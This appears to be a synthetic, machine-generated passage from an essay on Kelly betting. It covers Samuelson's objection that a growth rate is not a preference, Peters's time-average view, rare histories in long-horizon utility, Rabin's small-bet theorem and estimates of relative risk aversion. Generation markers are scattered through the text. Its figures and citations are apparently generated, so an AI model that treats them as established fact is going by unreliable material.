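Someone with linear utility cares only about average wealth, which rises with the stake, so they bet everything every time. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes this as the problem Kelly wanted to avoid, because the first loss then brings ruin. The chance of avoiding ruin is about 0.6% after 10 bets and one in 27,000 after 20. The limit on the world's wealth hardly reduces this risk, since the gambler would need 43 wins in a row to get near it, which has a chance of about one in 3.5 billion.

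Leo Breiman later proved the growth argument rigorously. Each bet adds about the same amount to the Kelly gambler's expected lead in log wealth, while good and bad luck partly cancel out. After 100 bets, a gambler who stakes 20% has about a 70% chance of being ahead of one who stakes 10%. The chance rises to about 94% after 1,000 bets, and after 10,000 the gambler who stakes 20% is almost certain to be ahead.

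Being ahead of other gamblers does not guarantee a profit. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, describes 1,000 simulated runs of 700 bets, each with an expected profit of 14% of the stake. Gamblers started with $1,000 and staked the Kelly fraction of their wealth, which for a single bet is the expected profit per dollar divided by the odds. Their median final wealth was $17,269, and in 166 runs they ended with more than $100,000. But in 130 runs they made no profit, and in the worst run they had $18 left. Staking half as much cut the median to $8,043 and the number of runs without a profit to 46.

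### A growth rate is not a preference

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted Kelly's mathematics but denied that investment advice followed from it. In *The Backward Art of Investing Money*, he argued that only people with log utility should maximize the long-run growth rate.

The 60% bet shows why. Someone with root utility should stake about 38% of their wealth each time, and someone with −1/x about 10%, however many bets are still to come. After 100 bets, the median wealth of the person who stakes 38% is only $111, compared with $749 for the Kelly gambler, who stakes 20%. Yet to someone with root utility, staking 38% throughout is as good as receiving $5,050 for certain, while staking 20% is as good as receiving only about $1,980. They know they will probably end up behind, but they accept this because the rare runs of luck are so profitable. The growth argument does not show that they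 are making a mistake.

Ziemba agrees that maximizing expected log wealth is optimal only for log utility, and that a Kelly investor can lose heavily over any period. He reports that Samuelson thought half the Kelly stake, or the utility function −1/x, explained the data better. The two nearly coincide here, since −1/x gives a stake of about 10%, half the Kelly stake of 20%. Harry Markowitz took a middle position. He showed that, with probability one, the Kelly investor eventually gets ahead and stays ahead forever, and he thought it fair to call this doing better in the long run. But he added that this does not necessarily make it the right choice for an investor with a finite life who will soon need the money.

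Other long-run goals besides growth also sound reasonable. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* proposes dividing the average growth rate by its standard deviation, to penalize erratic growth. Maximizing this measure in the same 60% bet means staking nothing.

Levy accepts Samuelson's objection but argues that it may not matter in practice, because only people with implausible preferences would stray far from the Kelly stake. At his limits for relative risk aversion, 0.75 and 1.15, the best stakes would be about 26% and 17%. This is a good answer if his limits are right, but the upper one depends on ignoring future earnings. If a relative risk aversion of 2 is reasonable, then staking half the Kelly amount is reasonable too.

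### Time averages in place of utility

Ole Peters, who objected to Menger's treatment of ticket prices, also makes the more radical claim that economists should never have averaged over possible outcomes. An expected value is an average across many imaginary copies of a person, but a real person lives through one sequence of events. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) provocatively describes such averaging as assuming "an infinite number of parallel universes".

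Peters's alternative is the growth rate of one person's wealth over time. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox*, he argues that Bernoulli found the right formula by accident. Bernoulli evidently wasn't thinking of growth over time, because he also accepted Cramer's square-root utility function, which has no such interpretation. Kelly thought utility "too general to shed any light on the specific problems" he was studying.

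*The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) extends the idea to other kinds of growth. It describes a gamble in which expected utility rises by 5% a round while any individual player's utility falls by about 5% a round in the long run. A fair coin that multiplies wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6 has this effect on someone with linear utility, because the average factor is 1.05 but a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. If gains and losses are fixed sums instead, maximizing the growth of wealth over time amounts to having linear utility. On this view, the right utility function depends on how wealth changes, not on personal taste.

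*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment that tested whether people behave this way. Subjects chose roughly as log utility implies when gambles multiplied their wealth, and roughly as linear utility implies when gambles added to it. This is evidence against the usual assumption that each person has one fixed utility function for wealth, but it doesn't show that people ought to choose this way.

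Time averages do not always match expected utility. *Risk Preferences in Time Lotteries* (2021) considers gambles in which the payment is certain but its date is not. Suppose someone receives $100 after either one year or three years, with equal probability. The two possible growth rates, $100 a year and about $33 a year, average about $67 a year. But if the gamble is repeated many times, the payments arrive every two years on average, so wealth grows by $50 a year. No utility function of wealth can remove this difference, because the uncertainty is about time, not money.

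Samuelson's objection applies to Peters too. The person with root utility can agree with Peters about the growth rate of their wealth and still prefer the larger stake. Calling expected values unphysical gives them no reason to care about growth instead. The time average also assumes endless repetition, as Peters accepts, and someone deciding once whether to insure a house has no long series to average over. The growth argument is most convincing for a fund that reinvests everything, bets often and pays nothing out until a distant date.

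### Histories that almost never happen

Even a very long series does not make people with other utility functions agree with Kelly. Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner (2026) explain why in *The Importance of Unlikely Events*. They consider an investor who chooses a policy once and keeps to it for many years. The share of good years will almost certainly be close to what the investor expects. The chance of a very different share shrinks exponentially as the number of years grows, but the effect of such a share on wealth grows exponentially too. For most utility functions, this effect on wealth is strong enough that histories that almost never happen determine which policy is best.

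In the 60% bet, nearly all the expected utility of a person with square-root utility comes from histories in which about 69% of the bets win. Their best stake, 38%, is the Kelly stake for someone who believes the chance of winning is 69%. A person with utility −1/x bets as if the chance were 55%. In general, investors with constant relative risk aversion below 1 choose as if they were optimists, and those above 1 as if they were pessimists. Logarithmic utility, with relative risk aversion of exactly 1, is the only member of the power family for which the best stake is determined by typical histories, those in which the share of winning bets is close to the true chance of winning.

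Over 1,000 bets, the chance that at least 69.3% will win is less than one in a billion. If about 69% do win, staking 38% of wealth each time would turn $100 into about $10^35, which is impossible. A gambler with root utility who took realistic limits on wealth into account could not rely on such winning records. By comparison, the typical Kelly gambler would have about $56 billion after 1,000 bets, well within the limit.

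Eden and colleagues also study utility functions that are unbounded in both directions, with relative risk aversion below 1 at very high wealth and above 1 near zero. Their example is x − 1/x. In each period, a stock gains 10% with probability 0.95 and loses 80% with probability 0.05, while cash loses 3%. An investor with linear utility would put everything in the stock. Under that strategy, expected wealth grows by 5.5% per period, but the expected value of 1/x grows by about 11%, so the 1/x term eventually outweighs the x term in expected utility. The investor with utility x − 1/x therefore holds about 87% in stock and 13% in cash.

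An economist studying this investor would almost always see wealth keep growing, and at high wealth x − 1/x is practically linear. The economist would conclude that the investor is risk-neutral and would be puzzled by the cash. The investor holds cash because of how the utility function curves at low levels of wealth, which the investor almost never faces.

Bounding utility does not remove this sensitivity. If every possible return is positive, for example, wealth never falls below its starting level, so adding a floor to −1/x below that level changes no choice. Utility is then bounded at both ends, but unusually bad histories still determine the best policy. Eden and colleagues leave open whether maximizing expected utility over such long periods is rational, and suggest that the theory may be "stretched beyond plausibility" there.

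### Rabin's theorem about small bets

Economists cannot observe such rare histories, so they usually measure risk aversion from ordinary choices. In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that small bets, which seem the easiest choices to study, are a poor guide to the utility of wealth.

Suppose someone maximizes the expected value of a concave utility function of wealth and would refuse an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11, whatever their wealth. This seemingly mild caution implies that they must also refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any sum at all.

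Refusing the bet means that the person values the last $10 they own more than the next $11, so the average value of a dollar falls by at least one eleventh between those two ranges of wealth. If the person refuses the bet at every level of wealth, the same drop recurs every $21, and the drops compound. By the time the person is $1,000 richer, an extra dollar is worth only about 1% of what it was. All possible gains together are worth no more than $210 would be if dollars kept their present value, so utility has an upper bound.

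Even if the person refused the bet only at every level up to $10,000 above their present wealth, a dollar at the top of that range would be worth so little to them that another $10^15 would add less utility than one cent does at their present wealth.

Log utility avoids Rabin's result because a person with log utility accepts the small bet whenever they own more than $110. A person with $100,000 and constant relative risk aversion would need a coefficient of about 900 to refuse it. So people who refuse such bets probably do so for reasons other than their total wealth, such as a dislike of losses. Levy accepts that other theories describe small bets better and applies his argument only to decisions that affect a large part of a person's wealth.

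### Estimates of relative risk aversion

Estimates from larger choices vary widely. Levy's list of published figures includes an average of 0.14 in an experiment, between 0 and 1 in one study, 2 in another, and 3 in a study of economic disasters. Raj Chetty inferred an average of 0.71 from how much people work.

*People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2022) collects 1,021 estimates of relative risk aversion from 92 studies that compare changes in consumption with returns on assets. The median estimate was 1.26 in economics and 17.82 in finance. Researchers often don't publish estimates that are statistically insignificant or have the wrong sign, which raises the published average. After correction for this, the mean was about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance, roughly a seventh of the uncorrected averages. The published version, *Relative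 Risk Aversion* (2025), reports the same corrected means.

Elminejad and colleagues warn against treating a mean of 1 as support for log utility. In standard models, log utility also implies a value of 1 for how readily people move consumption from one year to another when interest rates change, but the evidence suggests about one third. Even if the mean is 1, some individuals may be far above it and others far below.

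It is also unclear whether relative risk aversion stays the same as wealth changes. Levy cites several studies that support the view that it does, including one by Pierre-André Chiappori and Monica Paiella that used data on the same people over time. But the answer depends on what counts as wealth, as the earlier example of a guaranteed pension showed.

Demuynck and Hjertstrand tested their method on data from an experiment with 1,182 Dutch adults. Each subject divided money between two equally likely outcomes 25 times, at different prices. The method finds a range of relative risk aversion for each person, and a narrower range requires assuming that the person made more mistakes.

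| Priority given to a narrow range | Median lower limit | Median upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1.18 |
| High | 0.32 | 0.32 |

If the analysis gives high priority to constant relative risk aversion, practically everyone's choices fit it, and the average error in how people perceived prices has to rise only modestly, from about 21% to at most 28%. But errors of 21% are already large, so the experiment can't settle whether relative risk aversion is constant. Most subjects were also less cautious than log utility implies.

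### Why no data set reaches the tails

Better data would narrow these estimates but would not show whether utility is bounded. By Arrow's theorem, boundedness depends on relative risk aversion as wealth grows without limit and as it approaches zero. Every data set covers a finite range, over which a bounded function can match an unbounded one exactly. For example, the spliced version of log utility is bounded but equals log utility between one cent and $10^15.

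Even under constant relative risk aversion, utility functions with different bounds can imply nearly the same choices at realistic levels of wealth. A coefficient of 0.99 gives utility only a floor and one of 1.01 gives it only a ceiling, but an even chance of owning $50 or $200 is worth about $100.24 in the first case and $99.76 in the second. With a coefficient of 1.01, the ceiling would make someone refuse a coin toss, however large the prize for heads, only if tails divided their wealth by more than about 10^30. Falling from all the wealth in the world to one cent would divide it by only 10^17.
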